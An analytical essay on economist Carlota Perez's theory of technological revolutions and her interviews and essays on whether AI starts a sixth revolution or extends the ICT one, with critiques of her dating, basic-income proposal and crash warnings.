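# Carlota Perez on artificial intelligence: her interviews, talks and essays

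## Who Carlota Perez is and how her theory works

Carlota Perez is a British-Venezuelan scholar who studies how economies and societies absorb new technology. She began this work in the mid-1970s at the Central University of Venezuela, on a team studying why the price of oil had jumped. She told Amir Lebdioui in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025) that she looked for structural causes and found that practically everything in industry and the home depended on oil, electricity or petrochemicals. She then noticed how cheap microelectronics were becoming, and concluded that cheap chips would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation. She meant to use the idea in government rather than in a university. According to the *About* page of her website, she worked on technology transfer at Venezuela's Institute of Foreign Trade. From 1980 to 1983 she was the Ministry of Industry's first head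 of technological development, and set up Venezuela's first venture capital fund. In 1983 she took a research fellowship at the University of Sussex and began a long collaboration with Chris Freeman, an innovation economist whom she later married. The internet boom of the late 1990s turned her attention to finance, and she published *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* in 2002. She is still writing the sequel, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, about the role of governments.

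Perez's main claim is that market economies change in bursts. A group of related technologies arrives about every half century, and financiers fund the first, chaotic decades. A crash follows, and the gains reach most people only if governments then rewrite the rules. Her comments on AI rest on this theory, and she sees AI as a late part of a revolution that began in 1971.

### What she counts as a revolution

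In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) repeats the book's definition of a technological revolution as a "powerful and highly visible cluster of new and dynamic technologies ..." that can upend the whole economy and drive a long period of development. It generally includes a cheap input that every industry can use, such as coal, oil or chips. It also brings new products and processes, and an infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster, more reliable and much cheaper.

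The parts of a technological revolution have to reinforce one another, so Perez says green technology is not a revolution, though she thinks it is urgent. She told Lebdioui that expertise in solar power does not make anyone an expert in wind, whereas skills in chips, software and the internet build on each other. With each revolution, managers, engineers and investors also learn a new common sense about how to organise work, which she calls a techno-economic paradigm. Under mass production it meant standard products, tall hierarchies and economies of scale, and in the present revolution it means networks, flexibility and many small markets.

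She counts five revolutions. The starting years below come from her 2002 book, and *Finance and technical change* (Perez, 2004) repeats them. The turning points come from a chart in *From long waves to great surges* (Perez, 2015).

| Revolution and core countries | Starting event | Bubble | Turning point | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution (Britain) | 1771: Arkwright's cotton mill | Canal mania | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
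| Steam and railways (Britain) | 1829: the *Rocket* locomotive | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering (Britain, US, Germany) | 1875: Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant | London-funded building across the world | 1890–95 | Belle Époque; US Progressive Era |
| Oil, the automobile and mass production (US) | 1908: Ford's Model T | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
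| Information and communications technology, or ICT (US) | 1971: Intel's microprocessor | Internet in the 1990s; finance and housing in the 2000s | 2000–03, and again from 2008 | Not yet |

Each starting year marks an event striking enough to show entrepreneurs that a new field had opened. The gaps between these years average 50 years but are irregular, at 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Perez concedes that the dating is fuzzy. In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) move the first turning point to 1797–1801.

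The steel revolution fits her theory worst. It was worldwide. Perez told the magazine strategy+business that Argentina and Australia could now send grain and refrigerated meat to northern markets. It had several crashes, most of them far from the core countries. In the interview with Lebdioui, she dates its golden age, the Belle Époque, from 1871, four years before the revolution begins in her table.

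Perez deliberately gave up a more testable version of her theory. She started from the work of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who saw innovation as the engine of capitalism and described "long waves" of rising and falling output. In that tradition the 1920s belong to a downswing. Perez could not reconcile this with the American boom of that decade, when most of the technologies behind post-war prosperity first spread. So she stopped tracking output and began to track how far a set of technologies had spread through the economy, a process she calls a great surge of development. Unlike long waves, which anyone can check against statistical series, a great surge is, as she says herself, a historical narrative.

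Other scholars divide the same history differently. The economist Robert Gordon counts three industrial revolutions, and Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum counts four. Perez and Murray Leach hold that nobody can judge such schemes correct or incorrect, because each is a theory built around a particular question. I think that is candid, but it limits how far the theory can be trusted. Perez has four finished cases, which she chose and dated herself, so they are useful for suggesting what to look for in the present but are a weak basis for forecasts.

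### From installation to golden age

Perez divides each surge into an installation period and a deployment period of twenty to thirty years each, with a turning point between them. Installation starts when the previous revolution is wearing out. Established firms still earn profits but find fewer good ways to reinvest them. Idle money piles up, and its managers start looking for investments elsewhere.

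Perez explains why financiers, rather than the big established firms, lead at this stage by distinguishing production capital from financial capital. Production capital is money committed to making particular goods and services. A carmaker, for example, has sunk its money into plants, skills, suppliers and dealers, and cannot easily abandon them when something better appears. Financial capital is money seeking quick gains wherever they arise. An investor who believed in the old industries only has to give up that belief, and can back newcomers whom the established firms would resist.

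Not every financier will back a new technology. J.P. Morgan funded Edison in 1878, when electric light was a gamble, but at the height of his power he turned Henry Ford away because he thought cars were toys for the rich. In Perez's 2004 account, the first backers of a technological revolution tend to be family and friends, followed by venture capitalists. Schumpeter had also paired the entrepreneur with the banker, but he treated reckless banking as an accident that his model could leave out, whereas Perez makes it part of how a revolution unfolds.

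The extraordinary profits of the first successes draw in imitators, and then speculators. Perez calls this later part of installation the frenzy, and it ends when the financial bubble bursts. During the frenzy, financiers press for free markets, and governments largely let them have their way. New fortunes grow while older trades, and sometimes whole regions, lose their livelihoods.

Perez argues that although investors lose their money in the crash, their speculation has by then paid for infrastructure that later firms can use cheaply. It has also built up new industries large enough to lead growth and made the new way of working familiar to everyone. She therefore treats major bubbles as huge episodes of credit creation as well as folly. The argument works for money that went into canals, track or cable. It works much less well for money that merely bid up the price of houses or shares,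 and Perez herself calls the finance of the 2000s a casino.

The turning point follows the crash and may be a deep recession or years of slow and uneven growth. By then the technology is in place and people understand what it can do, but Perez does not expect markets alone to bring about a golden age. Financiers still prefer quick gains to patient investment in production. Businesses also need growing demand, which the people who lost their jobs and skills during installation cannot provide. Many of these people turn to populist leaders. Perez told Lebdioui that the main supporters of such leaders are "not the poor but the impoverished".

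By her reading, governments in the leading countries did three kinds of thing before every earlier golden age:

- They gave business a direction, using rules and public money to make socially useful investment the most profitable kind. She calls this directionality.
- They restrained monopolies and pushed finance back towards production.
- They spread the gains through welfare, education, health and public works.

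If they succeed, the deployment period begins. Production capital takes the lead from financial capital, and growth continues until the possibilities of that revolution run out in turn.

Perez thinks a revolution's early decades need fairly free finance, because nobody yet knows which experiments will work. She therefore doesn't call for an active state at all times, but she wants governments to protect the people hurt by the changes.

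The Victorian boom is an awkward case for her idea of state direction, because Perez and Murray Leach themselves list free markets as a guiding ideal of the railway age. They also write that a hands-off policy is still a policy choice, which is true, but counting it as state direction stretches the idea a long way. The detailed evidence will have to come from the sequel, which the *Research Project* page on Perez's website says is about the role of the state in the transition to golden ages.

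### Mass production, stage by stage

The fourth revolution shows the sequence most clearly. The 2002 book starts it in 1908 with the Model T, while the 2024 essay starts it in 1913 with Ford's assembly line. Cheap oil was the input, and roads and electricity networks were the infrastructure. Assembly lines and farm machinery destroyed many jobs while the new industries grew.

In the 1920s installation turned into frenzy. Americans poured money into cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity, and the share of all income going to the richest 1% of taxpayers rose to nearly a quarter. The crash of 1929 ended the boom. By Perez's dating, the turning point that followed lasted until 1933 in Europe and 1943 in the United States. Hitler and communist movements both drew on the resentment of those years. Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the same kind of people over the radio and, in Perez's view,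 actually improved their lives. Perez and Murray Leach remark that it was hard at the time to imagine that the workers queueing at soup kitchens could soon own a suburban house with a car outside.

Government policy after the Second World War helped to make that possible. Mortgages, unemployment insurance, free education and healthcare gave workers the security to buy, and strong unions supported their wages, so mass consumption finally matched mass production. Once a home had electricity and a refrigerator, it was easy to add a washing machine, a freezer and a colour television. Perez dates this boom 1945–71 in the 2024 essay and 1950–73 in the interview with Lebdioui, but the difference doesn't affect her argument. She acknowledges that not everyone gained, since poor countries stayed stuck exporting raw materials, and that the suburban way of life led to the climate crisis.

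By the 1970s the possibilities of mass production were running out, which Perez blames for the decade's mix of inflation and stagnation. The technologies of the next revolution were already in limited use. Early semiconductors had made radios and other audio equipment portable, and the first integrated circuits had gone into hearing aids and military devices.

This account is persuasive as a story but weaker as proof that state policy produces golden ages, because a world war came between the crash and the boom. War spending and post-war reconstruction could also explain the boom, and Perez dates the end of the American turning point to 1943, when the war was still on.

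Perez and Murray Leach also disagree with the French economist Thomas Piketty about inequality. Piketty treats its post-war fall as an exception in the history of industrial capitalism. Perez and Murray Leach see it as part of a recurring pattern, and object that the American figures Piketty compiled with Emmanuel Saez span only one full technological revolution. But those figures cannot establish a pattern across five revolutions either, so for the earlier golden ages Perez and Murray Leach have to rely on looser evidence, such as the social insurance that European states introduced before 1914.

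### Does technology decide?

Perez's theory can sound like technological determinism, the view that technology fixes the course of society, because it has every revolution pass through the same stages. When Lebdioui asked whether she was a determinist, she replied, "Not at all." She explained that more is always technically feasible than society will accept, and that society will accept more than is profitable. In her account, technology opens a range of options, economic, social and political groups fight over which to pursue, and the state often settles the matter through regulation. She said people who believe that a technology will do whatever it can do "have obviously not looked back at history". She is just as impatient with policymakers who ignore technology, because they cannot see which options it has opened and which it has closed.

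Her best evidence is again mass production. Stalin, Hitler and the democracies that managed demand as Keynes advised all used the same technologies to build very different societies. Perez and Murray Leach point out that even among the democracies, the United States, Germany and the Nordic countries organised business and welfare differently. This seems to me a good answer to the charge as Lebdioui put it.

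A different worry is that the sequence seems hard to avoid. Perez and Murray Leach describe the bubble as inevitable, and they trace the recurring stages to human behaviour under capitalism rather than to the technology. Politics can therefore do much to shape what follows a crash, but apparently little to prevent one. Perez does believe that understanding the pattern could soften it. She told Lebdioui that if governments in the 1970s had recognised that mass production was exhausted, they would have known to encourage experiment while protecting its victims.

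Perez's theory is not deterministic, because it leaves to politics whether a revolution ends in a golden age, but this also makes it hard to refute. A golden age would fit the pattern, and the lack of one could be explained by governments' failure to act. Perez says that both the installation period and the turning point have lasted longer in the present revolution than in any earlier one, and her *Research Project* page lists the reason among the questions she has to answer in the new book.

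## What she said before ChatGPT: Exponential View, jobs and basic income

Perez had been explaining the missing golden age for years when she discussed it with Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, on his podcast *Exponential View*. Harvard Business Review carried the episode, "Bubbles, Golden Ages, and Tech Revolutions", on 16 October 2019. Her *Interviews and Podcasts* page lists three of its topics: a new welfare state, how a universal basic income could increase innovation, and whether a golden age is close. She does not mention AI in her notes on the episode.

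She did talk about AI elsewhere in those years, usually as one digital technology among several. In *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?* (strategy+business, 2017), she said that robots and AI were already replacing many jobs and would probably replace more. In May 2020 she spoke on "Blockchain and AI in the Information Age" at Consensus, a cryptocurrency conference. On her *Videos of Lectures and Panels* page, she says she wanted to clear up a confusion about blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which people often link to her theory.

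In 2019 she appeared on the Basic Income Podcast in an episode titled "Why technological revolutions require welfare revolutions". She had already made that argument in nine blog posts about *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT.

### Her reply to *The Second Machine Age*

Brynjolfsson and McAfee divide industrial history into two ages, one in which machines replaced muscle power and one, now beginning, in which they replace brain power. Perez (2016), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, praises their account of the technology and of the jobs it threatens. But she objects that by treating almost two centuries as a single age, they ignore what governments learned from the upheavals during that time.

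In the third post, Perez (2017) concedes that technology's move from physical to mental work is a real break with the past, and that the ICT revolution may be the first of a new set of revolutions. She also agrees that most of the productivity gains are still to come. In the sixth post, Perez (2018) rejects the view that enough new jobs will appear because they always have.

Perez reads Brynjolfsson and McAfee as treating scarce work and extreme inequality as permanent effects of digital technology. She thinks both come from the way capitalism absorbs any big technical change, and that politics can reverse them. In the fourth post, Perez (2017) quotes their remark that employment grew alongside productivity until the end of the twentieth century. She replies that someone could have written the same in 1938 about the years before the 1929 crash, without knowing that a boom was coming.

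Perez argues that most new jobs come from less productive services that go with a new way of life. The new high-technology industries produce a great deal with few workers, and people spend the resulting wealth on these services. After the Second World War, they included construction, shops and government services for the suburbs. She writes that American manufacturing employment grew by less than 30% while total employment multiplied by five. The second figure cannot be right, since American employment outside farming less than doubled between 1945 and 1970. But most of the growth did come from outside manufacturing, which supports her argument.

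She does not think markets produce these jobs by themselves. Besides the welfare policies behind the post-war boom, she points to training for the steel age. Germany and the United States educated engineers and skilled workers, while Britain was slow to do so. She adds that American employers each wanted the others to raise wages, but wages rose only after the Wagner Act of 1935 strengthened the unions. Perez admits that the new jobs may go to different people, in different places, from the old ones.

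Her concession about brain power is a problem for this argument. Displaced farm and factory workers could move into offices and shops partly because machines could not do that work. If AI can do much of it, a new way of life could create plenty of demand for services without creating many jobs. Leo Johnson, a partner at the consultancy PwC, made a similar point in the strategy+business conversation, suggesting that human skills could become "close to redundant". He then praised a neighbour who makes wine with about 200 local people. Perez answered only the part about the wine, asking whether community artisans could make everything people consume.

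She comes closer to an answer in the blog series, where she expects people to work with these machines rather than be wholly replaced by them, and sees growing demand for care, health and fitness. That is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how many people such work could employ.

### What would test her view of jobs

Perez expects job losses first and, if policy helps, new work later. Forecasts of automation cannot test this claim, because it concerns how many jobs employers cut and how many others appear. In the strategy+business conversation, Johnson cited a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford as estimating that machines could take over 47% of white-collar jobs in the United States and Britain by 2035. Frey and Osborne had in fact assessed American jobs of every kind, and only for whether machines could technically do them.

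Employment figures are a better test, but they are hard to interpret. A fall in office jobs would fit her account of the early decades. Strong growth in other jobs, without the sweeping reforms she considers necessary, would count against it. But she could reply that many of the new jobs paid badly or went to people other than those who had lost work, which national totals could not confirm or rule out.

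Totals cannot isolate the effect of AI either, because higher interest rates or a correction after a few years of heavy recruitment can slow hiring. A better test would compare hiring at firms that use AI heavily with hiring at similar firms that do not.

Perez's claim is about what happens over decades and after governments act, so even firm proof that AI had destroyed many jobs would not show whether she is right.

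### Basic income

Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend better schools, more start-ups, more visas for skilled immigrants, and higher taxes on pollution, land and top incomes. Perez supports most of this but calls it timid given the upheaval they predict. They write that many of the right policies have little to do with the technologies themselves, while she thinks policy has to fit the technology. She also thinks they neglect the environment and the world outside the United States.

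Her own proposals go much further. She would move taxes from wages and profits to energy, materials and transport, which would make it cheaper to employ people and more expensive to waste resources. She would open education to adults throughout their lives. In the eighth post, Perez (2018) suggests discouraging speculation with a 90% tax on capital gains made within a day, falling in steps to 10% after five years and 2% after ten.

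In the final post, Perez (2018) proposes a basic income to address irregular work. Every citizen of the advanced countries would receive a modest payment from birth to death, enough for food, transport and minimal shelter. It would replace unemployment benefit but not disability or other benefits. She thinks it would help innovation, because people could train, start something of their own or wait for a job that suits their skills.

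The tax system would recover the payment from people who earn enough. They would pay no tax until their earnings reached one and a half to two times the basic income, and would have returned the whole payment by the time they earned four times as much as it. If the payment were $10,000, tax would start at earnings of $15,000 to $20,000 and recover the full $10,000 by $40,000. The average tax rate on earnings between those points would be 40 to 50%, before any tax to fund other spending. Perez designed the scheme to avoid penalising work, and it does so for the lowest earners, but people who earn a little more would face a steep rate.

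She also says that only those who need the payment would keep it, and in 2017 she guessed that the net cost would be little more than governments already spend on unemployment, child support and the effects of poverty. This looks too optimistic because the payment goes to individuals from birth, so a millionaire's children would keep it unless the tax office assessed whole households.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee prefer a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. Perez objects that employers would use the subsidy to cut wages, and that officials would struggle to calculate payments for people whose income changes every month. Her point about wages applies best to schemes that pay only people in work, such as Britain's former tax credits. A negative income tax can also support people with no job, and with suitable rates it can leave everyone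 with the same final income as her scheme. Her argument about timing is better, since a basic income arrives every month without anyone having to report a drop in earnings first. She also blurs the two ideas. In 2017 she named Milton Friedman as a supporter of universal basic income, but he proposed a negative income tax.

Perez responds to the worry that people would stop working if they received a basic income by saying that experiments have not proved they would. The lack of proof is a reason to run larger trials, but it doesn't show that a permanent, national payment would have no effect on work.

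### The turning point moves

Perez wants bold policy now because she believes the present is a turning point. But she has changed her mind about when it ends. In her 2002 book, she treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, which meant deployment would soon begin. After the financial crisis, in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), she still placed the world "at a crucial turning point". In 2017 she counted two major bubbles, in internet shares and in easy credit, and thought a third crash plausible.

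On 31 March 2019 she wrote on Twitter that there had been "2 frenzies" without a golden age, and that she saw the present as the 1930s. She added that the power of AI, robots, blockchain and other technologies was "there to be shaped".

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagreed in about 2021. He argued that deployment had followed the dot-com crash much as readers of the 2002 book would expect. More than four billion people had gained access to the internet. Some of the best returns had come from established companies such as Apple and Amazon, which looks like production capital taking over. Thompson also saw signs that the revolution was ageing, such as new products saturating their markets very quickly. But he said he was unsure of his rebuttal.

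Thompson also pointed out that Perez's 2002 book did not assume a good outcome. Perez had described Hitler's war economy as a kind of alignment between the state and mass production. Thompson thought China's use of digital technology for surveillance and censorship might be a modern equivalent, in which case the deployment period could already have begun without bringing a golden age.

Much of this dispute depends on what deployment means. Thompson has the better case if it means how far a technology has spread, which is what Perez chose to track when she gave up long waves of output, but Perez can reasonably say that deployment has not begun if it also requires broadly shared prosperity. History does not clearly support this stricter test. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation*, an issue of a newsletter about the future, notes that steel and electricity were deployed during a time of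 extreme inequality and violent industrial unrest. Its author thinks the ICT surge is nearly over and expects another in the late 2020s, perhaps based on biology or new materials.

Perez gave her own explanation in a blog post of June 2022, after a pandemic that she had hoped might open the way to a golden age. According to Just Two Things, she offered six reasons for the delay:

- This revolution changes mental work, where earlier ones changed manual work.
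- It is global, and therefore more complicated.
- Its infrastructure arrived late.
- Global finance has too much power.
- Political and business leaders stay in office into old age.
- China's rise has changed the world economy.

In *Articles and Blogs*, Perez attributes three of the reasons to the revolution itself and three to its context, and singles out China and finance as the main ones. Digital Economy Dispatch's *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (2022) quotes her as calling the split between finance and production "the most acute impediment". She argues that money pushes up the price of existing assets instead of funding new production, so owners grow richer while people who live on salaries fall behind.

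Each reason is believable, but together they make the theory harder to refute. Perez can extend the turning point whenever a golden age fails to appear, and with six explanations available, one will usually fit. She had good grounds for revising her dates after 2008, since a second crash of that size was unexpected under her original scheme. But a theory that can be revised in this way needs some limit. Art Kleiner, the editor of strategy+business, wrote in 2017 that past turning points had lasted between two and 17 years. Counting from the dot-com crash of 2000, the current one had already reached the top of that range, and by her 2022 post it had lasted 22 years.

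## The 2024 essay: why she says AI is not a new revolution

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, published by the opinion outlet Project Syndicate on 11 March 2024, Perez gave her own view on whether another revolution had begun. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a former IBM executive who has followed her work since 2005, had recently asked her whether AI could be the start of a sixth technological revolution. She told him that it continued the ICT revolution, and then sent him the essay, which she plans to expand in her next book.

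Perez calls AI revolutionary because she expects it to create new platforms and to transform or eliminate many industries. But she writes that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". Her definition of a technological revolution requires many innovations that reinforce one another, so no single technology can be one.

She also argues that AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. All of them mechanise mental work, so she treats them as stages of one revolution. Microprocessors, computers and software came first, followed by the internet and the globalisation it made possible. AI, robotics and the Internet of Things (machines and household objects that exchange data online) may now form a third stage, or "third leap". She presents this leap only as a possibility, but she says without hedging that AI belongs to the ICT revolution.

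Finally, she points to populism and new giant monopolies, which she considers typical of the middle of a revolution. Both are easy to find today. If she is right, a sixth revolution would be early, since each of the others began when its predecessor was wearing out. But this evidence depends on her having dated the turning point correctly, and she has already moved that date more than once.

### Plastics, electricity and steel

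Perez's closest comparison is with plastics. In the 1930s, industry learned to make polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber from petrochemicals. Manufacturers soon used synthetic materials in industries from textiles to construction. Packaging became cheaper, and people got used to throwing things away. Synthetics also made many skills useless and ruined several countries that depended on exporting natural materials. Yet all this happened within the mass-production revolution, and Perez thinks AI is arriving within the ICT revolution in the same way.

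Electricity changed even more. Factories had driven their machines with belts from a central steam engine, and electric power let them connect each machine directly. Plants grew larger and production became steadier. Electric trams allowed cities to spread, and safe lighting filled theatres, restaurants and streets. Perez says electricity "certainly looked like a revolution", but that neither electrical equipment nor long-distance cables would have been possible without cheap steel. She counts electrical engineering from the 1890s onward as one branch of the steel and heavy engineering revolution.

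Electricity, however, is a poor comparison for AI because it was a founding technology of the third revolution. Perez includes it in that revolution's name, and Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in 1882, only seven years after Carnegie's steel plant. ChatGPT, by contrast, appeared half a century after the microprocessor.

Bessemer steel is the most awkward case for her, because an observer in the 1860s could have correctly called it a railway technology and still missed its main importance. It replaced brittle, rust-prone iron in that decade, midway through the age of railways, and allowed trains to go further and faster and ships to carry stronger gear. Perez describes steel at this stage as "impressive and transformative, but not yet a revolution". Then the open-hearth process and other improvements made it cheap enough to become a key input of the next revolution, which she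 dates from Carnegie's Bessemer plant in 1875.

Perez recognises that a new technology can blend into the current revolution, as plastics did, or be a forerunner of the next, as steel was and as early computers were in the 1950s and 1960s. She is certain that AI will become part of the ICT revolution, but thinks it could also prepare the way for a sixth revolution, which might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. If AI follows the path of steel, though, it could be the main input of that revolution.

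Her boundaries between revolutions are also loose. She suggests biotechnology as a core of the sixth revolution, but she lists CRISPR gene editing among the technologies that microelectronics and the internet made possible, so a biotechnology boom could count as a late success of the ICT revolution or as the start of the next one.

The dates are also a difficulty for her argument. Nylon and polystyrene arrived roughly 25 years after the Model T, but ChatGPT came 51 years after Intel's microprocessor. Based on the average gap between the starting years she gives for the revolutions, a sixth would have begun in about 2021. Based on the longest gap, it would begin in 2034. Perez believes the ICT revolution is moving much more slowly than the earlier ones did, and AI is a midway technology only if she is right about that.

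### What dependence can prove

Perez calls AI's dependence on the internet and microprocessors "the crucial point" in her case that AI is not a new revolution. But by that standard only the first revolution would count, because every later one has depended on technology from its predecessors. Railways needed iron and steam engines, cars needed steel, and assembly lines needed electric motors. Perez herself writes that the steel revolution relied heavily on steam engines.

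Her argument would be stronger if it looked at what AI makes cheap. By her definition, a revolution generally brings its own cheap input. AI still runs on chips, the fifth revolution's cheap input, which suggests that it is a new use for them. But the work AI does could become an input for every industry. That would be a strong reason to call AI a new revolution, especially if its work kept getting much cheaper after chips had stopped doing so. Perez doesn't discuss these prices in the essay.

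### The case for a sixth revolution

Robinson and Schwartz make the strongest case against her in *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?* (American Affairs, 2024). They argue that the ICT revolution is running out. Smartphone sales peaked in 2018, and the cost of each transistor on a chip stopped falling reliably after 2014. Between June 2023 and June 2024, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced $191 billion in share buybacks rather than invest the money in new output.

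Robinson and Schwartz expect the next wave to combine AI with renewable energy, new materials and a second generation of biotechnology, so Perez's point about single technologies does not apply to their argument. They also explain how these technologies would support each other. Google's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists can then build using newer genetic techniques. Cheap renewable power could run the computers, and automation could make up for a shrinking supply of cheap labour as populations age.

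Robinson and Schwartz also dispute her explanation for the missing golden age. Perez says speculation has drawn money away from production. They reply that American banks have earned much lower returns on equity over the past decade than they did from 1984 to 2008. They attribute weak investment to the companies that lead the ICT economy, which profit from patents, software and brands and need little physical capital. In their view, the fifth revolution has already run its course, and workers in rich countries did not do well out of it.

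Bank profits are a narrow test of Perez's claim, because much speculation takes place outside banks. The buybacks are also weaker evidence now, because Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have since spent enormous sums on data centres. The leading ICT companies did find something to invest in, but it was AI, so their spending fits either side's account. Renewable energy is the weakest part of the package, because Perez can say that expertise in solar power is of little use in wind power. Robinson and Schwartz think AI will very likely be the main technology of the next wave, but they present that wave as only one of three scenarios. The others are a longer ICT revolution along Perez's lines and a decade of crisis in which threatened interests block change.

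Part of the dispute is about definitions, which no fact about AI could settle. *AI and the Economy* (2026) counts AI as the latest of six waves of innovation, on the grounds that digitalisation transformed the exchange of information while AI is transforming cognition. Perez classes both as the mechanisation of mental work.

Patents offer a more concrete test. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a new emerging technological paradigm*, studied 23,915 organisations that applied for AI patents between 2000 and 2016. They agree with Perez that AI is rooted in ICT, but they looked for signs that it was moving away:

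- The core ICT industries' share of AI patents fell from about half to about 35%.
- The 50 most active applicants filed about half of AI patents in the early 2000s and less than 30% by the mid-2010s.
- By 2016, organisations founded since 2000 filed 55% of AI patents.
- Applicants filed 79% more patents outside AI in the three years after their first AI patent than in the three years before. Such patenting grew by about 6% over three years in the whole sample.

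Damioli and colleagues conclude that AI may be producing a new paradigm because, like earlier paradigms, it has spread widely and brought in new firms. But by Perez's count, neither plastics, which spread from chemical companies to every industry, nor the internet, which brought in many young companies, started a new revolution. Organisations that were already expanding their research may also have been the most likely to try AI, which could explain much of the 79%. In the published version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), they allow that AI may instead be "a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm", a view Perez could agree with.

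### Three marks of a revolution

Perez gave a more general test in her October 2025 interview with Lebdioui, naming three features that make a set of technologies a revolution. She used it to explain why green technology does not qualify. She did not apply it to AI, though she listed AI among the ICT skills that reinforce one another.

The first feature is a capacity to raise productivity and cut costs across the economy. The American think tank ITIF, in *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025), calculates that US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year afterwards. It hopes AI will help to reverse the slowdown. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth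 in the medium term. AI probably has the capacity Perez asks for, even if national statistics take years to show it. Computers also took decades to affect the whole economy.

AI passes the second test, that the skills involved should reinforce one another, but this supports Perez's view because AI's closest links are with chips, software and the internet. For a sixth revolution, advances in AI, biology and materials would have to reinforce one another just as strongly. Protein design is a promising example, but it is only one field.

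The third feature is a new infrastructure that expands markets and makes them easier to reach, as canals, railways, highways and the internet did. AI fits this feature least well, because people reach it through the internet they already had. Data centres are new and expensive, but they do not connect sellers with new buyers. They could be compared to electricity networks, which were part of the infrastructure of mass production even though they supplied power rather than access to customers. But data centres still deliver AI over the internet, which is the fifth revolution's network.

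By these tests, AI looks more like part of the ICT revolution than a separate one. But the tests describe how AI fits into the economy today, and in the 1860s steel would also have looked more like part of the existing revolution than the start of a new one.

### Why the label matters, and how AI has changed since

Perez says the question of whether AI is a new revolution "is not as pedantic as it may seem", because her advice to governments depends on the answer. She recommends room for experiment early in a revolution and state direction midway through. If AI were starting a sixth revolution, her theory would imply a long period of relative freedom for AI companies. But she considers AI part of the fifth, the ICT revolution, so she wants governments to steer it now. She thinks they should already understand how to handle ICT, since it is no longer new.

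AI's progress since the essay makes that hard to accept for AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human testers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse at work that needed judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

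Task length is weak evidence of whether AI is a revolution in Perez's sense, which concerns the whole economy. But it undermines the inference from "ICT is mature" to "we know how to manage AI", because governments can understand the internet well and still have little idea what AI will be able to do in two years.

AI also differs from plastics in that it can help invent its successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*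 (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Perez could fairly answer that engineers have long used computers to design better chips, so this kind of feedback is already part of the ICT revolution. But if AI also speeds up biology and materials science, the sixth revolution she imagines could arrive before the fifth has had its golden age. Her theory has no precedent for that, and her advice for the two stages would then conflict. Her call for governments to protect people who lose their livelihoods would still hold, because she applies it to every stage. It would be harder to decide how tightly to direct the AI companies, since her case for directing them assumes that the experimental period is over.

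## Interviews and talks since 2025: a likely crash and the policies she wants

Perez's clearest warning about AI investment appears in John Thornhill's August 2025 Financial Times column "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI", which The Irish Times reprinted. Most of the column is Thornhill's own argument, and he quotes Perez directly only twice. She says, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," and, on speculation and global debt, warns of "a trigger for gigantic instability". According to Thornhill, she reasons that the end of an AI bubble could lead to even bigger upheavals because investors prefer speculative games such as cryptocurrency to productive investment, and because the world owes more than three times its annual output.

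Thornhill, not Perez, writes that AI is still in a "manic installation phase" and that a crash, or several, seems likely. The first claim does not quite match Perez's account. Two months later she told Lebdioui that the world was living through the turning point, which in her theory comes after installation and its frenzy. An AI bubble now would be a third frenzy, in the middle of a turning point that began in 2000.

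Her remark about golden ages is also a weaker forecast than it sounds. The ICT revolution has already had two crashes, so by her own rule it does not need another, and the case for one has to rest on the state of AI investment itself. She told Lebdioui that governments answered both crashes "with free money to continue the casino". That would explain why no golden age followed, but a third crash could end the same way. She does seem to expect another crash. In a line on the press page of her website, also from August 2025, Matheus Silva reports her view that crashes marked every cycle of innovation and quotes her as saying that today "is no different".

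### Is AI investment heading for a crash?

In 2025 technology companies appeared to be spending far more on AI than they earned from it. Thornhill wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would spend $750 billion on data centres over two years, and cited MIT researchers who found that 95% of the companies they surveyed were getting no return from generative AI. Wladawsky-Berger quotes The Economist's estimate that large American technology firms invested over $400 billion that year, while AI brought in about $50 billion a year.

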